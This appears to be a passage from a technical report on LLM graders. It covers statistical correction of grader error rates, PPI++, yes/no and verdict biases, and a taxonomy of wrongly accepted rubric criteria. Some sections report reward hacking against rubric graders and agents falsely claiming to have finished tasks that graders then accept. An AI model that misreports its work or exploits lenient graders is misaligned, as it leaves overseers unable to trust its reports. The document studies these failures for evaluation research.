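A single TPR and TNR for the whole rubric would hide this problem. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups of cases, such as short and long responses, then correcting each group and combining the results. The same method could apply to groups of similar criteria, but each group would need its own human labels.

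### Working back to the true rate

Solving the first equation for θ gives a way to correct the score:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+\text{TNR}-1}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the earlier example, it corrects the reported 94.4% to (0.944 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21, or 92.5%. The denominator is J, so the formula fails when the grader does no better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the condition that the TPR must be higher than the false positive rate.

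*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust the pass mark rather than the score. Suppose a developer wants to show that a system fails less than 10% of the time, using a grader that flags 80% of real failures and 5% of good responses. The grader would flag 12.5% of responses from a system that fails exactly 10% of the time, so the limit on flagged responses becomes 12.5%.

The error rates must come from a *calibration sample*, a set of responses that both people and the grader have judged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a grader to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. In the calibration sample, the grader accepted 61 of the 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of the 94 others, for a J of 0.84. The study used these rates to correct the grader's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. To estimate the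 uncertainty, it redrew the papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and took the range of the middle 95% of results.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If the grader judges $n$ unlabelled responses, and the calibration sample has $m_1$ met and $m_0$ unmet cases, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

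The first term comes from the limited number of graded responses, and grading more responses can shrink it as far as needed. The other two come from the limited number of human labels. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, their intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the crossover.

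### Why a small J causes trouble

The correction divides by J, so it enlarges any error in its inputs. A one-point error in the reported score becomes 1.2 points when J is 0.84 and 4.8 points when J is 0.21.

Errors in the calibration rates can distort the score even more. The grader that reports 94.4% when the truth is 92.5% has a TPR of 0.96. Its corrected score would be 84% if the calibration sample gave a TPR of 0.98, and 102% if the sample gave 0.94. Measuring a TPR of 0.96 to within two points takes about 370 comments labelled as valid, and even that leaves the corrected score uncertain by roughly nine points in each direction.

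It is tempting to spend most of the labels on unmet cases, because the TNR is the worse of the two rates. But the variance formula multiplies each rate's error by the share of cases it applies to. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first, then choosing the rest so that

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{TNR}}{1-\text{TPR}}}$$

For a system with a true rate of 90% and a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, this rule gives about 150 met and 50 unmet cases out of 200. The rule is an approximation for graders whose TPR and TNR are both close to 1. It is also hard to follow exactly, because nobody knows which cases are met until someone has labelled them.

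A random sample of good work may contain very few unmet cases. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether products and films recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. Only three of the labelled items in the film data were missing from the catalogue, so the TNR was estimated from those three. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero, and the study kept the raw rates as its main result.

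More labels can't help if the grader's verdicts carry no information. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that checked how agents handled customer transactions. In one batch, it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. When the reported defect rate is zero, the correction formula returns zero or a negative number.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports 35 corrected values, 30 of which are above 100%. For 28 of those 30, the whole confidence interval is also above 100%, so sampling error can't explain the pattern. The study seems to have misapplied the formula. The formula takes the share of cases a grader accepts, but the values entered were the graders' accuracies. When a grader's accuracy, TPR and TNR are all equal, the formula then returns exactly 100%, whatever their shared value. Small differences between the three would push the result above or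 below 100%.

### Using the labels directly

The correction needs human labels anyway, so one could skip the grader and report the average of the labels. Lee and colleagues compared the two options. They say that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, given a TPR of 0.9, a TNR of 0.7 and a reported score of 30%. That case is unusually easy, because a reported 30% corrects to a true rate of zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. For a system with a true rate of 50%, correcting the grader's score with 200 labels, split evenly, gives an interval about 18 points wide. Labeling 200 randomly chosen responses and skipping the grader gives an interval about 14 points wide.

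The correction beats plain labelling only if the grader is accurate enough. If the TPR and TNR are equal, J must be above 0.71 even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

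*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) makes better use of the same labels and doesn't divide by J. It takes the grader's score on the unlabelled responses and subtracts the grader's average error on the labelled ones. Suppose the grader accepts 60% of the unlabelled responses. In a labelled sample from the same system, it accepts 62% while people accept 52%. PPI subtracts the 10-point difference from 60%, which gives an estimate of 50%.

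A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{unlabelled}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of labelled responses that people accept, and the bracket is the difference between the grader's met-rates on the two sets. If the grader's met-rate is lower on the labelled sample than on the rest, the estimate rises above $\bar{Y}$. The weight λ controls how far it moves and is set to minimize the estimate's variance. For a useless grader, λ is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

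In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in large samples, even plain PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for every imperfect grader that beats chance. In their simulations with TPR and TNR both at 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

They also tried the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with human labels for a tenth of the data, or only 41 to 49 votes. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. In half of the six combinations of grader and opponent, intervals around the raw score never contained the true value. But the graders were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, an interval from the human-labeled votes alone would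 be about 24 to 26 points wide, so the graders don't seem to have narrowed the intervals.

PPI is reliable only when the labelled responses are a fair sample of the system under test. Lee and colleagues show how it fails when they aren't. Suppose a grader has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, and the calibration sample comes from a system with a true rate of 25%. The grader gives that system a score of 45%, which is 20 points too high. It gives a new system with a true rate of 50% a score of 60%. PPI subtracts the old 20-point error and gets 40%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gets exactly 50%.

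The main advantage of the older formula is that a developer can measure the grader's error rates once and use them for every later system without labelling anything new. This assumes that the error rates depend on the grader and not on the system being graded.

### Fitting many graders at once

Jain and colleagues built their correction on this idea. Their 14 graders' verdicts on the 14 models' feedback gave a table of 196 pass rates. They assumed that each rate follows the formula at the start of this discussion, with one true rate for each model's feedback and one TPR and one TNR for each model as a grader. They then estimated these 42 unknowns by computing the values that best fit the table.

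Pass rates alone aren't enough to find the graders' error rates, because good feedback graded accurately can produce the same pass rates as worse feedback graded generously. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. The researchers added a penalty for estimates that strayed from the values established by human labels, heaviest for the TNR. To test the method, they hid the labels for some of the six human-labelled systems and predicted those systems' true rates. With one labelled system, the method did about as well as the best voting rule. With five, its reported maximum error fell to 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the voting rule.

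The 1.2-point figure is a typical error, not the worst one. When five of the six systems supply labels, only one is left to predict, so each test gives a single error, and the researchers averaged these errors over the possible choices. The six systems were also much alike: five had true rates between 92.8% and 95.4%, and the sixth had 86.5%. Without any grader, guessing that each system matched the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression does better than that, but it hasn't been tested on a system of very different quality. It also requires a lot of labelling, which took about 200 hours for the feedback from five of the systems.

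### Whether error rates carry over to new systems

Jain and colleagues assume that a grader's TPR and TNR are the same for every system. They call this a strong assumption and note that both rates could vary with the difficulty of the problem or with the system that wrote the feedback. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption and warn that the length or style of responses could make it false. Their Chatbot Arena test doesn't settle whether the assumption holds, because they drew the calibration labels from the same pool of comparisons that they then scored.

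Fiedler (2026) tested this directly in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. Two larger models graded the written reasoning with the final answer letter removed. The reference labels came from the benchmark's answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

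In biology, the error rates varied widely with the model being graded. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. The other grader, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma 3.

Fiedler then imitated a common situation, in which a developer has labels for an existing model and wants to compare it with a new one. The rates measured on Qwen served to correct both models' scores. The table gives Gemma's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

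| Subject and grader | True gap | Raw scores | Corrected with Qwen's rates | Corrected with each model's own rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
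| Law, Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +5.5 |

In all eight comparisons, correcting with Qwen's rates moved the estimate further from the truth. This happened because applying the same correction to both scores divides the raw difference between them by J, which can enlarge a difference but can't reverse one that points the wrong way. In biology, the correction made a wrong result look more certain, because the 95% intervals were entirely below zero.

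Using each model's own error rates removed most of the false confidence but required twice as many labels, and the intervals in biology were still about 100 points wide or more. PPI++ used no more labels than the shared correction and split them between the two models. Its estimates were close to the truth in maths and law. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at about three times its true size.

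The design of the test may explain part of the biology result. The graders had to say whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the reference label recorded only whether the final answer was right. If a model picked the right letter after thin or faulty reasoning, a grader that properly rejected the response would have a lower TPR. Both graders accepted the same 74.6% of Gemma's correct biology answers, which is consistent with the rest having too little reasoning to accept. Even if this guess is right, the shared correction would still fail, because systems in ordinary use also differ in how much they explain, and the formula doesn't account for why a grader rejects a response.

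Chen and colleagues' results weakly support the same conclusion. GPT-5.2's J was 0.46 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 for each of the other two opponents. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 labels, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Correcting a score with error rates measured on a different task is even riskier. Rao and Callison-Burch's HealthBench sample had a true rate of 54%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates on it imply a raw score of about 40%. Correcting that score with the same model's error rates on chemistry answers lowers it to 19%, further from the true rate.

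Fiedler recommends measuring J for each of the two systems and checking whether the difference could be zero. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same error rates for both systems, but the lack of one doesn't make sharing them safe. In maths, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both graders, yet correcting with shared rates still produced a false gap between the systems.

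How much a mismatch matters can be worked out in advance. If the rates for a new system differ from the borrowed ones by ΔTPR and ΔTNR, its corrected score will be off by

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta\text{TPR} - (1-\theta)\,\Delta\text{TNR}}{J}$$

where J is the borrowed value. Take a grader with a J of 0.52, like the better ones in Ren's comparison, and a new system with a true rate of 80%. If the TPR on that system is just five points lower than on the old one, the corrected score comes out 7.7 points too low. Many of the gaps that developers want to measure are smaller than that, and for those a few hundred labels from the new system are worth more than any number of labels from the old one.

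## Saying yes and judging generously are different tendencies

The correction formulas need a grader's error rates but not the cause of its errors. The cause matters once a developer rewords the question. If the prompt asks whether a criterion is unmet instead of met, a lenient grader will still err in the response's favour, while a grader biased toward the word "yes" will err against it.

The second tendency is acquiescence, which survey researchers have studied for decades. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate by one of them, Jon Krosnick, that the effect is around 10%. Respondents may agree out of deference, since disagreeing can feel like contradicting whoever wrote the questionnaire.

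Questionnaire designers use reversed items to guard against acquiescence. A survey of job satisfaction might include both "I enjoy my work" and "I dislike my work". Agreeing with both is better evidence of a habit of agreeing than of how the respondent feels about the job. The habit's effect also tends to cancel out in the total satisfaction score, because agreeing with the first item raises the score and agreeing with the second lowers it.

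### Reversing the question for a grader

The same test works on a grader. A developer asks "Is this criterion met?" and, in a separate call, "Is this criterion unmet?" If the criterion is positive and the response doesn't meet it, each tendency predicts a different pair of answers:

| Grader | "Is it met?" | "Is it unmet?" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | yes |
| Lenient | yes | no |
| Acquiescent | yes | yes |
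| Prefers the word "no" | no | no |

A grader that answers "yes" to both a question and its opposite, or "no" to both, contradicts itself, which reveals a problem even if nobody knows the right answer. A grader that is only lenient answers the two questions consistently, so detecting leniency also requires a reference label.

Real graders have these tendencies to some degree, so the test compares rates. Let $y_m$ be the share of "yes" answers to "Is it met?" and $y_u$ the share of "yes" answers to "Is it unmet?". The second question implies a met-rate of $1-y_u$. The average of the two met-rates and the difference between them are

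$$m = \frac{y_m + (1-y_u)}{2} \qquad b = y_m - (1-y_u) = y_m + y_u - 1$$

The difference $b$ is 0 for a consistent grader, +1 for one that always answers "yes" and −1 for one that always answers "no". Comparing $m$ with the true rate shows leniency. Here are two invented graders judging 100 positive criteria, of which 50 are met:

| Grader | "Yes, it is met" | "Yes, it is unmet" | m | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
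| Lenient | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0 |
| Acquiescent | 70 | 70 | 50% | +0.40 |

The two graders look the same on the ordinary question. Averaging each grader's results across both questions would remove the acquiescent grader's 20-point error but leave the lenient grader's error unchanged.

Averaging works only if neither rate is cut off at 0% or 100%. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that otherwise the average is off by half of the amount cut off. Suppose a grader would accept 95% of responses if it had no preference for "yes" or "no", but a preference for "yes" shifts each rate by 10 points. The first question gives 100% instead of 105%, the second implies 85%, and the average is 92.5% instead of 95%.

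The reversed question also needs careful wording. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from sentences containing words like "probably" and "might". Accuracy was 52.3% when the reversed question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. In conversation, people often ask "Is it not correct that...?" when they expect a yes, so many of those answers may reflect a sensible reading of an ambiguous question.

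"Is it unmet?" is safer than "Is it not met?" for this reason. But even the clearest reversal in the study, from "Is it true that...?" to "Is it false that...?", lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 58.4%. Some contradictory pairs of answers will come from confusion rather than a preference for yes or no.

### Which way models lean

Braun gave five models questions about legal texts, drawn from seven English tasks, one German and one Polish. Each question came in five phrasings:

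- a neutral choice, such as "Valid" or "Void"
- a plain yes/no question ("Is this clause valid?")
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree...?"
- "Do you disagree...?"

An acquiescent model should endorse the first option more often when the question invites agreement. In English, all five models did the opposite. Answers against the first option rose by 31% to 203% when a plain yes/no question replaced the neutral choice. Braun also reports that "no" became more common under "Do you disagree...?" for four of the five models, even though "no" means agreement there. The paper concludes that the models have a bias towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

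The second finding depends on a doubtful comparison. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to "Do you disagree...?" with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral version. But answering "no" amounts to agreeing that the clause is valid, which is the first option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times and the second 479 times, then answered "no" to the disagreement question 1,390 times. That is a 190% rise from 479 but a 52% fall from 2,915. A model that stuck to its neutral answers would have said "no" 2,915 times, and Braun's comparison would have shown a rise of about 500%.

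The questions about agreeing and disagreeing form a reversed pair, so Braun's English counts also give $b$. The first three columns show how often each model endorsed the first option:

| Model | Neutral choice | "Do you agree?" (yes) | "Do you disagree?" (no) | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | +0.28 |
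| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | −0.02 |

On this test, four of the five models answered "yes" too often, and GPT-4o showed almost no bias toward either answer. The Polish counts give a positive $b$ for all five models, from +0.07 to +0.62, while the German results are mixed. Braun found no clear pattern in either language.

The drop from the neutral column is real, but it may not reflect a preference for "no". The models endorsed the first option less often than under the neutral prompt, whether endorsing it meant answering "yes" or "no". The neutral prompt always named that option first, which may have made it more attractive. "Do you disagree...?" is also harder to follow, so confusion could explain some of the extra "yes" answers. Braun tested only one prompt for each phrasing, asked for one-word answers, and used models that are now old. The study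 shows that phrasing strongly affects the answers, but it doesn't establish a general preference for either word.

Hasan and colleagues found no common direction either. They worded their questions so that "yes" was the right answer for some valid and some invalid inferences, and "no" was the right answer for the rest. A model's lean is its accuracy where "yes" was right minus its accuracy where "no" was right. Fifteen of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no", with leans ranging from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 at −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini at −0.34. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could.

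A model may say "no" too often because it is biased against the word "yes" or because it requires too much evidence. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated these causes by asking questions such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored how much each tool would help, from −3 to +3. They then estimated the score at which each model would say "yes" half the time, which should be about zero. This score was above zero for 18 of 21 models, so those models endorsed helpful actions too rarely.

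The researchers then reversed the question for 16 models, with wordings such as "Is using the tool a mistake?". A high demand for evidence, τ, makes a model reluctant to endorse the tool under both wordings. A preference for "no", k, makes it look reluctant under the original wording and eager under the reversed one. The estimates of reluctance under the two wordings are therefore τ + k and τ − k. If they were +4 and −3, τ would be 0.5 and k would be 3.5, so nearly all of the apparent caution under the original wording would come from the preference for "no".

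Four of the 16 models fitted that description: GLM-4-32B and three versions of Qwen3.5. The other 12 were still reluctant after the researchers removed the preference for "no". The researchers could not have distinguished the two groups with only one wording of the question.

### Answer word, position and verdict

Even a reversed pair does not separate several possible causes of a "yes" answer. The model may favor the word itself, the option listed first in the prompt (often "yes"), or agreement with whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these separately. The study covers 1.35 million trials of ten frontier models in 23 configurations, which differ in how much reasoning the model may do.

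The questions concern 20 moral dilemmas, in each of which one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Huang asked "Do you APPROVE...?" and "Do you OPPOSE...?" about that course and changed nothing else in the prompt. Each question appeared once with "yes" printed before "no" and once with the order swapped. Both orders yield a value of $b$, and simple arithmetic splits them:

$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}}{2} \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

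A preference for a word survives the swap, while a preference for a place on the page changes sign.

The word term still doesn't separate the word "yes" from the affirmative verdict it expresses, so Huang replaced the words with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Each question had eight versions, covering every combination of approve or oppose, the two letter assignments, and the two printing orders. Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter or a position. If the model still picks the letter that means yes more than half the time, it has what Huang calls *verdict attachment*.

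Two models show why the extra step matters. All values run from −1 to +1:

| Component | Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reversed pair, "yes" first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Answer word (positive = "yes") | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position (positive = first option) | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Letter (positive = A) | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Verdict attachment (positive = affirmative) | +0.04 | +0.42 |

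Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" to only about 5% of the questions (a value of −0.91), when a consistent model would average 50%. This apparent strong tendency to reject disappeared when the model answered with letters. The model instead preferred the word "no", the option printed last and, in the letter test, B.

Luna passes the ordinary reversed-question test, answering "yes" about 46% of the time. When letters replaced the words "yes" and "no", it chose the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, so it often affirmed both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it. The ordinary test misses this because it always pairs the word "yes" with the affirmative verdict and measures only their combined effect. Luna may have a bias towards affirming that is cancelled out by an equal bias towards the word "no", or the bias towards affirming may arise only when letters replace words.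 Huang's results don't show which explanation is correct.

If a developer always asks for "yes" or "no", only the combined effect changes scores, and Luna's was close to zero on these questions. The hidden component becomes a problem if the developer later switches to another answer format, because scores could then rise even though neither the model nor the responses had changed.

Huang repeated the letter test with other labels, such as 1 and 2 or plus and minus signs. Luna's verdict attachment appeared with every set of labels and at every reasoning level, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42. But it depended on how the question was reversed. When Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two differently worded questions about opposite courses of action, the attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and a preference for the word "no" appeared, at −0.29. "Approve"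 and "oppose" may not be exact opposites for a model with mixed views, which would make it easier to affirm both.

The Sonnet 4.5 figures have a different weakness. Only 43% of the model's planned sets of yes/no questions produced usable answers throughout, and its A/B result covers only 11 of the 18 dilemmas. With 1 and 2 as labels, all 18 dilemmas contributed and the verdict attachment was −0.13. The model's preference for "no" is large enough that these gaps cast little doubt on it, but the claim that it had no verdict attachment is less certain.

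Reasoning reduced some of these effects. When Sonnet 4.5 could think before answering, its result on the ordinary pair moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.22 at the high setting, while its result on the ordinary pair barely moved. Someone who ran only the ordinary test on Luna would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

The effects were also largest on dilemmas where a model had no clear preference, and they vanished where it leaned strongly one way. A set of easy questions can therefore make a susceptible model look unbiased.

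### From moral questions to rubrics

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) provides the closest evidence on grading. It gave 14 grader models positive and negated versions of the same evaluation question in four tasks. Their judgments differed greatly between the two wordings, and model families differed in whether they tended to agree or reject. So answer preferences affect graders, but a model's preference on a moral question may not have the same size or direction when it grades with a rubric.

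In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna was lenient on chemistry answers but very strict on HealthBench. Every criterion in both sets was positive, so a fixed tendency to say yes would have raised the share of criteria it marked as met in both. It may have had such a tendency, but something stronger outweighed it on HealthBench.

The decision model Jev returns only probabilities, so it has no answer word to prefer, but the amount of evidence it required still varied with the task. It was lenient on both sets of criteria, yet Dong and colleagues found it too reluctant to endorse helpful actions. *DeFrame* (2026), which studied how positive and negative wording affects social bias in models' answers, also found that the direction of the effect varied with the task.

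Rubric grading also differs from these experiments in ways that could weaken answer preferences. A HealthBench-style grader writes a short explanation along with its true/false verdict, while Braun and Huang mostly asked for a bare answer. Many criteria are also clear-cut, and Huang's results suggest that answer preferences matter most in close cases. A close case in rubric grading would be deciding whether a vague warning counts as a list of symptoms.

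### A crossed test on one criterion

A developer can run Huang's test on a single criterion. Take "lists signs of stomach bleeding that need urgent care" from the ibuprofen rubric, and 100 responses that include plenty of vague warnings. Suppose people judge that 50 of them meet the criterion. The grader then judges each response in eight separate calls. The table shows, with invented numbers, how many times it picked the letter that stood for "yes":

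| Question | "A for yes or B for no" | "B for no or A for yes" | "B for yes or A for no" | "A for no or B for yes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criterion met? | 78 | 74 | 70 | 66 | 72 |
| Is the criterion unmet? | 54 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 48 |

The averages separate the tendencies:

- **Leniency:** The first question gives a met-rate of 72%. The second implies 52%, because the grader denied that the criterion was unmet 52 times. Their average is 62%, which is 12 points above the true rate.
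- **Verdict attachment:** The grader gave an affirmative answer 60% of the time across both questions, 10 points more than a consistent grader would. On Huang's scale this is +0.20.
- **Letter:** It chose "yes" 64% of the time when A meant "yes" and 56% when B did, so a liking for A moves the result by 4 points in either direction.
- **Position:** It chose "yes" 62% of the time when "yes" came first and 58% when it came second, a shift of 2 points in either direction.

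A developer who asked only "Is the criterion met?", with letters and orders balanced, would get a score 22 points too high. Leniency accounts for 12 of those points and verdict attachment for 10. Averaging the two questions would remove only the 10 points from verdict attachment.

Graders usually answer in words, so the test needs four more calls, with "yes" and "no" in both orders. Suppose the grader says "yes, it is met" for 62 responses and "yes, it is unmet" for 38. These answers are consistent, so leniency alone makes its yes/no scores 12 points too high. Adding a reversed question to the normal grading prompt would not help, and switching the prompt to letters would make the scores worse.

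The 12 points could also arise because the grader tends to find whatever a criterion describes, good or bad. Repeating the test on a penalty criterion would show this, because "met" is then the unfavourable verdict.

The test's precision depends more on the number of responses than on the number of calls, because the twelve answers about one response are not independent evidence. Huang's 1.35 million trials are limited in the same way, since they cover only 20 dilemmas. If the 12 points of leniency came from 17 wrong acceptances and 5 wrong rejections, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 21 points. Asking about the same 100 responses in more ways would barely narrow the interval, while labelling 400 responses would roughly halve it.

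## How an unmet criterion comes to be accepted

The crossed test measures how far a grader errs in a response's favour, but it doesn't show why. Sometimes the grader detects that something is missing and accepts the response anyway. This is leniency proper, and a stricter standard would correct it. Sometimes the grader can't distinguish a response with the gap from one without it, so it accepts both. These errors look equally generous, but a stricter standard would only make the grader reject both responses.

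### Six kinds of misreading

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorts 53,447 wrong acceptances by cause. They come from training runs on medical and science questions in which every criterion was positive. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, gave the verdicts. A "met" verdict counted as wrong only if three leading models all disagreed with it. GPT-5.4 then compared the grader's explanation with those of the three models and wrote one sentence on what the grader had failed to enforce. A smaller model sorted these sentences into types.

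The examples in this table are invented. They use the earlier question from someone who has stomach pain after two weeks on ibuprofen.

| Group | Error | Share | Criterion | What the response offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction (36.0%) | Missing part | 32.9% | Tells the user to stop taking ibuprofen and see a doctor | "Stop taking it." |
| | Short list | 3.1% | Names three signs of stomach bleeding | Names two |
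| Implied content treated as stated (34.6%) | Unstated claim | 17.9% | States that naproxen carries a similar risk | "Ask a pharmacist before switching painkillers." |
| | Missing support | 16.6% | Explains why taking the drug with food doesn't remove the risk | Says that food doesn't remove the risk, but gives no reason |
| Wrong level of precision (29.4%) | Related concept | 8.3% | Warns of stomach bleeding | Warns of heartburn |
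| | Same topic only | 21.1% | States that the risk of bleeding rises with longer use | "Ibuprofen can be hard on the stomach." |

The graders made these errors even though their prompt included the usual rule that every part of a criterion must be met. A grader could wrongly apply the exception for examples listed after "such as" to required parts. But the three reference models used the same prompt, so its wording can't fully explain the errors.

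GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many wrong acceptances as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both. The mix also hardly changed between subjects or during training. The paper concludes that the errors reflect the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model.

The graders' similar mix of error types is weak evidence for that conclusion. Both judged answers to the same 600 questions, and any grader would make many partial-satisfaction errors with a rubric full of multi-part criteria. The error types also overlap, since a missing reason is hard to distinguish from a missing part. The pooled shares mostly describe GPT-4o-mini, which made about seven in eight of the errors.

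### Excusing a gap or overlooking it

A grader's explanation sometimes shows whether it noticed that a criterion was unmet. Peng and colleagues describe several cases from RuVerBench. One criterion required a coding agent to read a file before editing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a run in which the agent skipped this step, treating the file as already known because the agent had just created it. Another criterion required output in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user's prompt was in English. In both cases the grader applied its own standard of reasonable behaviour instead of the criterion.

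Other graders seem not to have noticed that a criterion was unmet, and to have treated something relevant as enough. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test (a statistical test) and industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion. GPT-5.4 accepted a set of software tests as free of repetition because the agent had merged some similar tests, although other repetitive ones remained.

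Of the six types of error, crediting an unstated claim is the closest to leniency, because the grader infers the claim and then accepts the inference as sufficient. Matching on topic alone is closer to a failure of discrimination, because the grader treats a vague remark as equivalent to a precise claim. Accepting a response with a missing part can be either, and the taxonomy doesn't distinguish between them.

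Some of the acceptances may not be errors, because people can reasonably disagree about how much a response may leave implied. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also compares its graders with medical and science experts on about 6,400 verdicts, using the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. The three reference models scored between 79 and 81, and gpt-oss-120b scored 80 in both subjects, so when gpt-oss-120b accepts a criterion that the reference models reject, experts might agree with either. GPT-4o-mini agreed less well with the experts, scoring 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so there is more reason to treat its disputed acceptances as errors.

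### Taking the agent's word

When a grader checks an agent's work, much of the evidence is the agent's own account. Sun and colleagues tested how much their graders relied on that account by starting with the usual input, the full text and the last five screenshots, and changing one part at a time.

| Change | Average effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
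| Remove the reasoning but keep the actions | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show three screenshots instead of five | less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Change nothing, but sample the answer with some randomness | little effect | 6–9% |

Changing the screenshots altered no more verdicts than expected by chance. Accuracy varied by only two or three points as the number of screenshots ranged from one to sixteen, with no trend.

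Relying on the text is reasonable up to a point. Runs could last 100 steps, so the text was the only record of most of a long run, and accuracy fell without it. But the agent wrote the text and may report a step it didn't finish. For example, an agent that has to export a report as a PDF might click "Export", write "I saved the report as a PDF" and stop, while the last screenshot still shows the box for entering a file name. A grader that relies on the text will accept the run.

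In two-thirds of all the errors in the study, the grader accepted an unfinished task. Graders made this mistake even though the prompt warned them that the history might contain false claims of success, so a warning alone doesn't prevent it. On the hard runs, graders also had more trouble with failures they had to read the screen to detect than with planning failures, which are visible in the text.

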